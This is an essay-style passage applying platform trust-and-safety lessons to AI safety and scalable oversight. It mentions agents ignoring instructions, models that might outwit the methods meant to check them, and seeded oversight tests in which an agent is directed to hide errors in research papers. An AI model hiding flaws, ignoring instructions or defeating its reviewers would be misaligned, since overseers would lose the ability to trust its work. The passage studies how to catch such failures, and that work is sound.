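*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) argues that AI companies are repeating mistakes that platform safety teams spent two decades learning to avoid. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, recommends involving experts from outside engineering, designing for safety from the start and publishing failures. Vykhrest also recommends preparing for unforeseen harms and working with the people most affected. These recommendations are sensible, but they concern how a company organises its work and don't show that any particular check would catch a dangerous model. Vykhrest accepts that advanced AI raises new technical problems, including agents that people could lose control of.

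In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, recalls that the company could greatly reduce the number of posts that broke its hate speech policy because it had defined what it was counting. People still reported harm that the policy didn't cover. A comment such as "nice sweater" can be bullying between two people with a history, and no rule about words will catch it. Iyer would rather ask users whether somebody had bullied them than count violations.

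An AI developer that measures only the bad behaviours on its list could make the same mistake. Asking users would help find harms they can recognise, such as an agent ignoring instructions, but wouldn't reveal a hidden flaw in code that appears to work. Iyer also doubts that hiring more reviewers would solve the platforms' problems and prefers changes to the product, such as limiting how many strangers a new account can contact. The closest equivalent for a coding agent is a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can access.

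The strongest argument against relying on platform experience is that platforms learned most of these lessons from mistakes they could survive. Victims complained, journalists investigated, and companies changed their rules. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment has no safe feedback loop of this kind. The platforms' main measures also depend on someone eventually recognising a bad submission. Most people can identify a scam ad once an investigator explains it, but even experts may disagree about whether a safety assessment of a highly capable model was wrong. In that case, nobody can calculate the false-approval rate.

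This objection counts much more against remedies than against warnings. A method that protects people from scam ads may fail against a model that understands the method better than its designers do. But if reviewers miss problems in ordinary code that people can understand, there is no reason to expect them to miss fewer when the task is harder. The objection is also weaker for today's coding agents, whose mistakes people can often identify, than for the future systems that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

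Suggestions for further research on scalable oversight include tests that a platform safety team would find familiar. In one, a team directs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts judge work that experts can grade. Both are seeded tests, because somebody knows the right answer in advance.
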